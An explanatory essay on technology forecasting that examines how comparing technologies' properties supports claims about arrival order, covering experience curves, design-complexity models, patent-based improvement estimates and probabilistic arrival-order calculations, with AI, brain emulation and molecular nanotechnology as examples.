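# Comparing technologies by their properties and mutual influence to forecast which scenario is plausible

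## The inference from properties to a plausible scenario

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and techniques people will have, how well these will work, and when. Definitions vary by profession. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines it as covering a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance and rate of spread. That is enough for a forecaster who follows a single technology, but many follow several and also want to know which will come first and how it will affect the others.

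The usual way of answering is to compare. A forecaster sets the technologies side by side, looks for the one that is improving fastest or that still needs the least, concludes that it will arrive before the rest, works out how it would speed them up, and offers the resulting course of events as the plausible future. Taken apart, this is an argument with four premises:

1. Comparability: technologies have properties that a forecaster can compare.
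2. Order: these properties determine which technology arrives first.
3. Influence: the first arrival changes the progress of the rest.
4. Plausibility: the scenario that follows this order is the plausible one.

Grinin and Grinin (2022) use this kind of inference in *Будущие технологии XXI столетия* ("Future Technologies of the 21st Century") to forecast a "cybernetic revolution", the third great change in production after the agrarian and industrial revolutions, in which self-regulating systems make goods and provide services with little or no human participation. They expect medicine to break through first, in the 2030s. *Technological Dimension of Big History and the Cybernetic Revolution* presents the same forecast and puts medicine at the centre of a wider convergence of medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies, abbreviated MANBRIC.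 A 2024 book by Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev extends the forecast to the next hundred years, and Harper, who reviewed it, considers the interplay of these technologies central to it. If robotics matured well before medicine, the convergence would have a different centre, and the account of the following decades would have to change.

### Arrival, order, influence and scenario

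A property is a feature that a forecaster can compare across technologies, such as cost, rate of improvement, design complexity or the number of prerequisites (things the technology needs before it can arrive). A technology's arrival is the date it first meets a stated threshold of performance, cost or use.

Arrival order, the sequence in which several technologies reach their thresholds, can change with the choice of threshold. Alexander Bain, a Scottish clockmaker, patented a machine for sending images by telegraph in 1843, and Giovanni Caselli's version served paying customers between Paris and Lyon from 1865. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. The fax therefore came first if the threshold is the first patent or first public service, but the telephone came first by well over half a century if the threshold is everyday use in offices. Two forecasters may disagree about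 the order only because they chose different thresholds.

One technology influences another when progress in the first speeds up or slows down progress in the second. Estimating this influence requires comparing how the second would progress with and without the first. Suppose technology B would arrive in 2060 without technology A, but in 2045 if A arrives in 2035. A's influence is then to bring B forward by fifteen years. Nobody can observe both dates, so any such estimate depends on a model or an analogy. Two fields may also speed up together because of a shared cause, which a forecaster may mistake for a link between them. For example, cheaper computer chips help both the people who train AI systems and the people who reconstruct brain tissue from microscope images.

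A scenario describes a sequence of future events and consists of several claims that must all hold. Calling it plausible means judging that it could happen and deserves serious attention, without giving it a probability. Amnuel's *Scientific and technical forecasting in futurology and science fiction literature* describes futurology as a field that builds mathematical models but comes close to science fiction in its descriptive parts. Scenarios about several technologies tend to combine modeling and fiction, since the dates may come from data while the writer supplies much of what happens between them.

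### The three example technologies

The usual example is the dispute over whether artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation or molecular nanotechnology would come first. People have long speculated about all three. *Futurism*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes the risks of AI as the forum's favourite futurist subject and also lists mind uploading and nanotechnology.

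Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence. Such systems already exist and are improving quickly, so the date AI arrives depends on the level of ability chosen as the threshold. In disputes over which technology will arrive first, the threshold is usually a system that can do nearly any intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person.

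Whole brain emulation, the technical name for mind uploading, means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Someone would have to scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, turn the scan into a model of how those cells affect one another, and find a computer large enough to run the model. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The idea is attractive because it might produce a thinking machine before anyone understands in general how thinking arises.

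Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules precisely. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the idea widely known in the 1980s. It goes far beyond the nanotechnology now on sale, such as coatings and fine powders, where manufacturers control the size of particles but not the position of each molecule.

AI, brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology are a useful example partly because they are hard to compare. For AI, forecasters can plot test scores and prices. For emulation, they have a list of steps, with some progress on each. For molecular nanotechnology, they mainly have calculations of what the finished machines could do. Writers have also argued that each technology could help to bring about the others, so a mistake about the order in which they arrive would affect the rest of the forecast.

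### What a technology can do and how people develop it

Forecasters easily confuse the properties of a technology with the properties of its development. The first kind includes how fast the technology works, how precise it is and what it can make. The second kind includes what each step of development costs, how much performance rises in a year and what has to exist beforehand, and only these properties bear directly on timing.

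Human flight shows why a capability alone can't tell us when a technology will arrive. Balloons and aeroplanes both carry people through the air, but a balloon built by the Montgolfier brothers carried two men over Paris in November 1783, 120 years before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The aeroplane came later because it needed an engine that was light for its power and a way for the pilot to keep it balanced in the air, whereas the balloon needed cloth, paper and a fire.

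Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also uses flight to argue that most technological goals are "disjunctive", meaning that only one route has to succeed. People learned to fly without recreating a bird's wing. If separate routes would reach a goal in the years *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ, the goal arrives in the earliest of those years, min(*T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ). A forecaster who has studied one route well has therefore found at most a latest date for the goal, because an unexamined route may be faster. The same reasoning weakens a sceptic's case that a capability is far away because one approach to it is hopeless.

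An artefact's capabilities still affect its arrival date indirectly, because the prospect of large profits or a military advantage draws money and people, which may speed up improvement. Capabilities matter more directly at the influence step, because they determine how much an early arrival helps other technologies. A forecaster therefore needs both kinds of property, but for different purposes. It is a mistake to treat a technology as near because it would be powerful. This mistake is easier to make with molecular nanotechnology than with AI, because so much of the work on nanotechnology concerns finished machines.

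Properties of a technology's development, such as its growth rate, can also mislead. As LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* explains, nobody can tell an exponential curve from the early stages of a logistic curve, which later flattens towards a ceiling. A logistic curve with ceiling *K* and growth rate *r* is *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *t*₀ is the year when it reaches half the ceiling. Long before that year, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the expression is almost equal to the exponential *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). When a technology is at one per cent of its ceiling, the two curves differ by about one per cent, which is less than the error in most measurements of performance. A forecaster may therefore know the past growth rate exactly and still not know whether it will last until the threshold.

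### How each premise can fail

The four premises are independent enough that any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Airships and aeroplanes show how comparability can fail. In 1900 a forecaster could have plotted the speed of airships, which had flown under power since Henri Giffard's steam-driven craft of 1852. No aeroplane had yet carried a pilot in sustained, controlled flight, so there was no aeroplane speed to plot beside it. The rest of the argument held. The aeroplane's own properties, including the weight of the available engines, strongly influenced when it arrived. Work on airships also contributed to aeroplanes. Alberto Santos-Dumont, who rounded the Eiffel Tower in an airship in 1901, flew an aeroplane in 1906. A scenario in which airships led and aeroplanes followed would have been sensible, but the forecaster had no common scale for comparing the two.

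The order premise failed for nuclear energy. In 1942, a comparison of prerequisites would have put nuclear electricity ahead of the plutonium bomb. A power station needed a reactor and a turbine, while the bomb needed a reactor, a chemical plant to extract plutonium from the irradiated fuel, and a way to compress the metal within microseconds. Yet the United States exploded a plutonium device in July 1945, and an American experimental reactor first powered a few light bulbs in December 1951. The bomb came first because of the war. The wartime reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium and sent their heat into the Columbia River instead of generating electricity. The bomb project still influenced nuclear power, since it left behind reactor designs, materials and trained people that the industry could use. A scenario that started from the bomb would therefore have been plausible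 enough.

Two technologies can arrive in the expected order even if the first did little to bring about the second. Chess has few rules and a clear result, so it was reasonable to guess that machines would master it before translation, and they did. The ratings of chess programs climbed for decades before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But Deep Blue depended on chips that its engineers had designed for searching chess positions, which were of little use for translation. Translation improved chiefly through programs that learned from large collections of text.

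The plausibility premise is the easiest to overlook, because by that stage the forecaster has already done the technical work. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), describes a 1966 Time magazine scenario for the year 2000 in which only a tenth of the population worked. Computers and automatic machinery did arrive and sped up progress in many other industries, but about 137 million people in the United States had jobs in 2000, close to half the population. A forecaster could have been right about the machines, their order and their effects on one another, but wrong about society, because the scenario also included a claim about what employers and workers would do.

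Dan Luu, a programmer, checked the past predictions of well-known futurists and found that those who applied a few big ideas to every question generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. One such idea was the supreme importance of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Luu also judged that these forecasters had a shallow grasp of the particular subjects, so the finding is not clear evidence against the plausibility premise. But it does suggest that being right about one strong trend helps forecasters less than people expect.

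The form of technology road maps encourages the same oversight. Medvedev's text on modelling systems for work with the future, *Системное моделирование целевой системы, надсистемы и их изменений для работы с будущим* (2024), describes them as something like scenario maps for technologies alone, showing a sequence of results and breakthroughs but leaving out other events. Medvedev recalls thinking this approach exhaustive when he presented a student paper in St Gallen 22 years earlier.

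### Where forecasters use the comparison

Technology foresight, the organised attempt by governments and firms to look ahead, routinely relies on comparison. The Eurasian Economic Commission's *Методы технологического прогнозирования* (2022) ("Methods of Technological Forecasting") covers, in order, the life cycle of a technology, its replacement by another, and technological change across a whole economy. The inference is easiest for replacement, because two technologies that compete to do the same job, such as two ways of storing data, share a natural measure like cost per unit stored. AI, brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology do different jobs, so a forecaster has to construct a common measure before comparing them.

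In research planning, the order in which technologies arrive matters because an early arrival can make other work cheaper or pointless. A funder who wants a map of the connections in a brain, and who expects software to trace nerve fibres reliably within five years, may do better to buy microscopes now and leave the tracing until later. The National Academies mention a related use: firms and governments try to predict a competitor's technical capabilities. Planners usually discover their mistakes within a few years and can correct them.

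The study of global catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or cripple a large part of humanity, seldom offers that correction. Researchers in this field care about the order in which technologies arrive because one technology may supply either the defence against another or the means to misuse it, and a society may not get a second attempt. Alexey Turchin and Mikhail Batin's Russian textbook on futurology (2013) ends its chapter on methods with a table that lists the merits and limits of each one separately. But a forecaster who compares technologies uses several methods in sequence, perhaps a fitted trend to estimate their rate of progress, judgement to estimate their order, and a historical analogy to estimate their influence on one another. A badly chosen threshold at the start will distort every later step.

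## Properties that predict how fast a technology improves

To fit a trend, a forecaster needs a measure that has been recorded for years. The usual choice is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor, a tonne of aluminium or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) concede in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that this measure is crude. It leaves out a computer's speed, size and storage capacity, and a transistor on a modern chip performs very differently from the separate components that engineers once wired together. But nearly everything on sale has a cost, so a forecaster can plot beer and computer memory on the same chart.

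### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = *B*e^(−*mt*)

Here *t* is the time in years, *B* is the initial cost and *m* determines how fast the cost falls. If *m* is 0.1, the cost drops by about 9.5 per cent a year and halves in about seven years.

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, replaces time with cumulative production, meaning all the units that anyone has made so far. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes:

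cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

The constant *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* determines how quickly costs fall as cumulative production grows. If the cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, so *b* = −ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about 0.32. The 200th unit costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64 per cent as much. The thousandth unit, about ten doublings after the first, costs 11 per cent as much as the first.

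Under Moore's law, a buyer who waits gets a cheaper product whatever anyone else does, while under Wright's law, costs fall only if somebody keeps producing, so a government that buys solar panels early makes later panels cheaper. Predicting when a technology will reach a given cost with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. For this reason, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) uses Moore's law for its main projections and keeps Wright's law for an appendix.

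Past data seldom show which law is right. If cumulative production itself grows exponentially, as *A*e^(*gt*), then putting that expression into Wright's law gives

cost = *aA*^(−*b*)e^(−*bgt*)

This is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls exponentially, by about 10.6 per cent a year. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this relationship decades ago. Nagy and colleagues later found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined, and that the fitted Wright's law exponent was close to *m*/*g* for each one.

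A forecaster could test Wright's law against Moore's law using a case in which production jumped for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War was such a case, because governments ordered huge numbers of weapons whatever the price. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, a study of that period indicates that the extra demand pushed prices down, as Wright's law implies, but that a simple exponential trend, as in Moore's law, predicted prices about equally well. Some specialists still strongly prefer Moore's law.

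### A test on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first statistically rigorous comparison of these laws and four others. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted each law to the data up to that year, and compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs.

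| Law | What the cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright, mainly at long range |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
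| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it |

The team measured error as the square root of the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost. This error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each further year ahead, which means a typical forecast is out by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. For electricity from household solar panels, data up to 2009 gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

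Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and the easiest costs to forecast included those of beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In most cases, forecasts from the two laws were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them does not confirm a forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how such errors grow over time, which matters when two cost curves might cross.

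The choice of data limits how well these results apply to new technologies. The comparison of 62 technologies included only those with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, which ruled out any invention abandoned after a few prototypes. The regularities therefore describe technologies that people kept making, and a forecaster who applies them to a laboratory device is assuming that people will keep making it too.

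### One curve for many parts

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied cheaper ways of manufacturing a fixed design and didn't consider improvement through new designs. Later forecasters extended his curve to whole industries and several generations of product.

*The structure of technological learning* (2026) criticises this practice with the example of electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The standard curve attributes every fall in cost to cumulative deployment, although several mechanisms may contribute. An electrolyser project includes the stack, where the reaction takes place, supporting equipment, engineering work and construction, and these may become cheaper for different reasons and at different speeds.

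Suppose, for example, that the stack makes up half the cost of the first plant and its cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, while the other half never gets cheaper. The first doubling cuts the total by 10 per cent. A forecaster who extends that rate over ten doublings expects a plant at 35 per cent of the original cost, but the actual figure is 55 per cent. The early data fit the forecaster's curve well, but the forecast is too low because the half that never gets cheaper makes up a growing share of the total.

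### Why some designs improve faster than others

Neither law explains why computer memory improves faster than beer. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, final version 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues trace the difference to how the parts of a design depend on one another.

In their model a technology consists of *n* parts, each with its own cost. A part can be a component or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Changing one part affects *d* parts in all, counting the part itself. Progress then consists of repeated attempts:

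1. An inventor picks a part at random.
2. The inventor identifies all *d* parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Each of those parts receives a new cost, drawn at random.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the inventor keeps the change. Otherwise everything stays as it was.

Suppose a single part affects nothing else, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A draw beats the present cost *c* with probability *c*, and a successful draw lowers the cost by *c*/2 on average, so the expected fall per attempt is *c*²/2. Once the cost has halved, success takes twice as many attempts on average and gains half as much. The average cost after *t* attempts is exactly 1/(1 + *t*), which in the long run is a power law like Wright's, with *b* = 1.

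When parts depend on one another, several draws have to turn out well together. If each part can cost at most 1 and the *d* affected parts now cost *C* in total, an attempt succeeds with probability *C*^*d*/*d*!, as long as *C* is no more than 1. When every part is already at a tenth of its highest cost, an attempt succeeds one time in 10 for *d* = 1, one in 50 for *d* = 2, about one in 220 for *d* = 3 and about one in 940 for *d* = 4.

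For large numbers of attempts, the result is

cost ∝ (attempts)^(−1/(*γd*))

where *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. With *γ* = 1 and *d* = 1, the cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles. With *d* = 3 it falls by about 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that studies of real industries often report. To make the whole technology ten times cheaper takes ten times as many attempts when *d* is 1, but a thousand times as many when *d* is 3. The number of parts, *n*, does not appear in the exponent. A large design made of nearly independent parts can eventually improve as fast as a small one, although it takes longer to settle into its long-run rate.

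In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. An inventor can lower a part's cost by changing that part or another part that affects it, and the change that affects the fewest parts succeeds most often. For each part, McNerney and colleagues count how many parts this easiest change affects, and they define the design's overall complexity, *d**, as the largest of these counts. The part with the largest count improves most slowly and eventually makes up most of the cost.

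In simulations of seven-part designs, each run 50,000 times, costs fell steadily when four parts tied for slowest to improve. When a single part was slower than all the others, costs stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. A trend fitted to the second kind of history partly reflects luck, and a flat decade is weak evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

The model assumes that inventors try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts. It also assumes that the links between parts never change, although engineers often make progress by redesigning them. The value of *d** depends on how finely one divides the design, since a car's fuel system can count as one part or a hundred. *γ* is also hard to measure separately, so a technology might improve slowly because its parts are highly interconnected or just because they are hard to improve.

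Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, carried out the first empirical test. They wanted to use design structure matrices, charts that record which parts of a product affect which others, but found only one for a technology whose improvement rate they knew. Instead, they counted six words in the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies. Inventors tend to use these words, which include "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", when one part or function causes trouble for another. The performance of these technologies had improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year.

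Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random groups of 14 technologies. Aircraft had the highest count, and medical CT scanners the lowest. But the correlation accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variation, and the word count is a rough measure of conflicts between parts. The researchers had dropped "problem" because inventors often used it for something other than such a conflict, and they left out genome sequencing because chemical formulas distorted the count. The result supports the direction of the model's prediction, but it isn't precise enough to estimate *d* reliably for any particular technology.

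Physics may explain some of the pattern. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts electrically. In a high-power machine, side effects grow with the power, and limits on weight and space force designers to give one component several jobs. These constraints may make such machines improve more slowly, however good their engineers are.

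### Estimating rates from patents

Measuring an improvement rate directly requires decades of performance figures, which nobody has collected for most technologies. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives software and clinical medicine as examples of fields that lack them. Patents cover far more technologies, and each patent lists related earlier patents, so researchers can trace how inventions build on one another.

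The number of patents in a field only weakly predicts how fast its technology improves. The correlation was 0.38 in the corrected figures of Benson and Magee (2016), published in *Correction*. A measure that combined how important a field's patents were with how quickly later inventors cited them was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76 in their original study, *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (2015).

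Researchers then looked at the whole citation network, in which every patent is a point and every citation a link. A patent's centrality measures its importance in that network, for example by the number of citation paths that run through it. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) compared possible predictors by fitting them to some technologies and testing them on others, over many random splits. The centrality of the cited patents was the most reliable predictor and accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in improvement rates.

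Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, applied this method to 97 per cent of US patents. They sorted the patents into 1,757 groups, each containing inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They then calculated each group's average centrality and converted it into a yearly improvement rate, using the relation between the two in 30 technologies whose rates were already known. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* lists the sources of those rates, which include scientific articles, magazines, industry reports and, for hybrid corn, field trials.

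The estimated improvement rates ranged from 1.9 to 228.8 per cent a year in the 2020 version. In the final 2021 version, according to MIT News, they ranged from 2 per cent for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 216 per cent for a group of systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80 per cent of technologies improved by less than 25 per cent a year. Those that improved faster than computer chips were mostly software.

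For the 30 technologies with known rates, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.8 with the measurements. That is impressive for a method that needs no performance data on the technology it assesses, but patents for those 30 technologies make up less than 15 per cent of the patent system. The highest estimates are the least secure because they concern software, where measured rates are scarce, and lie far above 65 per cent a year, the fastest rate among Basnet and Magee's 27 technologies. A forecaster can reasonably use the method to tell a fast field from a slow one, but it would be unwise to treat 216 per cent as a measured rate. The researchers have founded a company, TechNext, to develop the method, which makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

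*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and found that the forecasts had done badly. It suggests that the magazine put too much weight on scientific advances, and that watching for rapid improvement, as in computer chips, might work better.

### Technologies that nobody has built

Whole brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology have no units on sale, so a forecaster has no cost series for Moore's law and no cumulative production data for Wright's law. Even an excellent theory of how costs fall would apply only from the first unit onward, and disputes about which technology will come first are often about when that unit will exist.

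Forecasters can fill in the missing numbers with explicit assumptions. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does this for commercial fusion power. It applies Wright's law to equipment that factories might make repeatedly, such as magnets and lasers, and treats learning as one source of uncertainty in the estimated cost. Readers can then change the assumed learning rate, which can make a large difference. If costs fall by 10 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, the tenth plant costs about 70 per cent as much as the first, compared with about 48 per cent if they fall by 20 per cent.

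Patents can exist before a product does, so they offer a little more evidence. BananaIP, an intellectual-property firm, reports that Magee's group applied its earlier method to 11 emerging technologies and placed nuclear fusion among the slow ones. But citations take years to build up. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2017) found that adjusting centrality for a patent's age helped identify historically significant US patents earlier, but that patents still gathered citations much more slowly than scientific papers do. Singh and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 100 patents, which excludes many of the youngest fields.

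Searching patents by a technology's name can also turn up a different technology. A search for nanotechnology patents will find many coatings and powders, whose improvement has little bearing on molecular nanotechnology. For brain emulation, a forecaster could look up the improvement rates of microscopes and computer chips, but these are only some of the tools, and nobody knows how good they must become.

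A forecaster can judge the remaining properties from a plan or an early experiment. One is the size of the units people would build. Small units allow more repetition. If a 20 per cent learning rate holds throughout, the millionth copy of a small device costs about 1 per cent as much as the first, while the tenth copy of a giant plant still costs nearly half as much as the first. The weak point of this comparison is that it assumes the same learning rate for both. A large plant also contains many small repeated parts, and its builders may learn more from each plant than device makers learn from each device.

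The length of an experiment matters because improvement in the model of McNerney and colleagues depends on the number of attempts, not the number of years. Suppose two teams work on equally complex designs, with *γ* = 1 and *d* = 3, and one can try a change every day while the other can try only one a year. After the same long period, the first team has made 365 times as many attempts, and its product's cost has fallen by a factor about seven times larger, since the cube root of 365 is roughly 7. This deduction from a simplified model assumes that a team learns as much from a day's trial as from a year's. Slow experiments are often slow because they test the whole system, while short ones may test only a piece of it. Teams with enough money can also run slow experiments side by side.

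Dependence on physical plant also seems to slow improvement. A programmer can copy a new version of a program at almost no cost, whereas a fusion engineer may have to wait for a new magnet or a new building. The high patent-based estimates of software's improvement rate fit this expectation, but they come from the part of the method supported by the fewest measurements. The effect of plant is also hard to separate from that of design complexity, because Whitney's high-power machines are complex and depend on plant. A technology can become more dependent on plant as it grows. AI researchers can alter a training program in minutes, but to train the largest models they need data centres, power supplies and chips from some of the most expensive factories in the world.

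## The probability that one technology arrives before another

The technology that improves fastest does not always arrive first, because the date also depends on how far each one still has to go. If performance now stands at *P*, grows by a constant fraction *r* each year and has to reach *Q*, the wait is

years = ln(*Q*/*P*) / ln(1 + *r*)

Suppose one technology improves by 40 per cent a year but must become a thousand times better, while another improves by 10 per cent a year and needs to become only three times better. The fast one takes 20.5 years and the slow one 11.5.

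Misjudging how much a technology must improve causes a larger error in its forecast arrival date when the technology improves slowly. If the required improvement is ten times larger than the forecaster believed, a technology improving by 40 per cent a year arrives about 7 years later than forecast, and one improving by 10 per cent a year arrives about 24 years later. Estimates of the computing power needed for whole brain emulation differ by many factors of ten, because nobody knows how much of a cell's chemistry the model has to include.

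### How the threshold can reverse the order

A forecaster might measure two technologies, X and Y, on the same scale. X scores 10 today and improves by 10 per cent a year, while Y scores 1 and improves by 40 per cent. Y catches up after about 9.5 years, when both score about 25. X therefore arrives first if the threshold for arrival is below about 25, and Y does if it is higher. For example, X reaches 20 in 7.3 years and Y in 8.9, but Y reaches 100 in 13.7 years and X in 24.2.

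Whether the fax or the telephone came first also depends on whether arrival means a first public service or everyday use. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) used flying cars to make a similar distinction when explaining how she judged old predictions: a forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but one that they would be commonplace by then did not.

A fair comparison needs the same kind of threshold for both technologies. The first emulation of a human brain might run a thousand times slower than the original. It would meet the threshold if it only had to reproduce a person's behaviour, but it would fail the test usually applied to AI, which is to do a skilled person's work. A forecaster who used the easier threshold for emulation and the harder one for AI would favour emulation before looking at any evidence.

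### From two dates to a probability

Once the thresholds are settled, the forecaster can give each arrival date a probability distribution. Suppose technology A is expected in 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and technology B in 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. If both distributions are normal, the gap between the dates is normal too, and the probability that A comes first is

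P(A first) = Φ( (*μ*_B − *μ*_A) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² − 2*ρσ*_A*σ*_B) )

Here *μ* is an expected date, *σ* a standard deviation and *ρ* the correlation between the two dates. The function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the dates are independent, *ρ* is zero and the denominator is √(100 + 225), or about 18 years. The expected gap of 10 years is then 0.55 standard deviations, so A comes first with a probability of about 71 per cent, and a forecast that A will precede B has about a 29 per cent chance of being wrong.

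With a correlation of 0.6, the denominator shrinks to about 12 years and the probability rises to about 80 per cent. Correlation arises when the same cause moves both dates. A recession can cut research budgets in both fields, and cheaper computing can help both. A forecaster who underestimates how long engineering projects take will also probably put both dates too early. A delay that affects A and B equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the order is more certain than the dates.

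A correlation of 0.6 is a strong assumption, however. If shared causes always move both dates by the same number of years, those shifts must have a standard deviation of about 9.5 years, which leaves only about 3 years of uncertainty specific to A. The arrival dates of technologies that compete for the same engineers or money may even be negatively correlated, because extra resources for one delay the other. At a correlation of −0.6, the probability that A comes first falls to 67 per cent.

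The normal distribution is convenient but doesn't quite fit arrival dates, because it puts about a tenth of A's probability before 2027. If neither technology has arrived by then, discarding those cases raises the probability that A comes first under independence only from 71 to 73 per cent. The possibility that a technology never arrives matters more. If there is a one-in-five chance that A is impossible or that everyone gives up on it, while B is sure to arrive, the probability that A comes first drops from 71 to 57 per cent. A forecaster who assigns a date to molecular nanotechnology without allowing for this possibility will overstate its chances against any technology that already works.

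Adding a third technology also lowers the probability that the favourite arrives first. If technology C has the same distribution as B and all three dates are independent, A arrives before both with a probability of about 54 per cent. The complete order A, B, C has a probability of only 27 per cent.

### Cost as a random walk

These standard deviations were assumptions. Farmer and Lafond worked out how to estimate the uncertainty of a cost forecast from past costs. They start from Moore's law and treat it as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, then

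*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Every shock in a random walk is permanent, so if a shortage of materials doubles the price, the next forecast starts from the doubled price. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year does not affect later years.

The forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

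*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The term *τ* represents the shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast year, and *τ*²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated drift, which grows with each year of the forecast. With five past changes, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one year. Having 33 past changes cuts the twenty-year error nearly in half. Because *K* is also estimated, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 when *m* is 5 and close to 1 when *m* is 33.

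Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting (forecasting from past dates), as Nagy and colleagues had done. For each of 53 technologies, they started from every possible year, fitted the model to the five most recent changes, and forecast the cost in each later year, up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected.

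The reason seems to be that shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over to the next. They set *θ* to 0.63 for every technology because this value made the predicted errors match the observed ones. Estimates from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, and the tests largely rejected that value. The close fit therefore comes partly from tuning, although tuning one number can't do much to produce agreement across twenty horizons.

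The selection of technologies is a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to leave out, so the published errors are probably too small for a technology whose improvement is still in doubt. Even the remaining technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast at long horizons.

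They also found that costs which fell faster tended to fluctuate more. Faster progress shortens the wait, but it doesn't make the path smoother.

Farmer and Lafond's main example was solar panels. The price of a solar module had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, reaching 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and *K* was 0.15. These figures give a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. They estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

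They calculate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another in a given year as Φ(*M*/*S*), where *M* is the expected difference between the logarithms of the two costs and *S* is the standard deviation of that difference. As an example, they imagine a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost, like coal's, has no long-term trend. Solar's expected cost falls to a third after (ln 3)/0.10, or about 11 years, so the two expected costs should be equal in 2024. The probability that solar is cheaper that year is therefore only 50 per cent. By 2030 it rises to about 72 per cent if the competitor's cost never changes, and to less if that cost also fluctuates.

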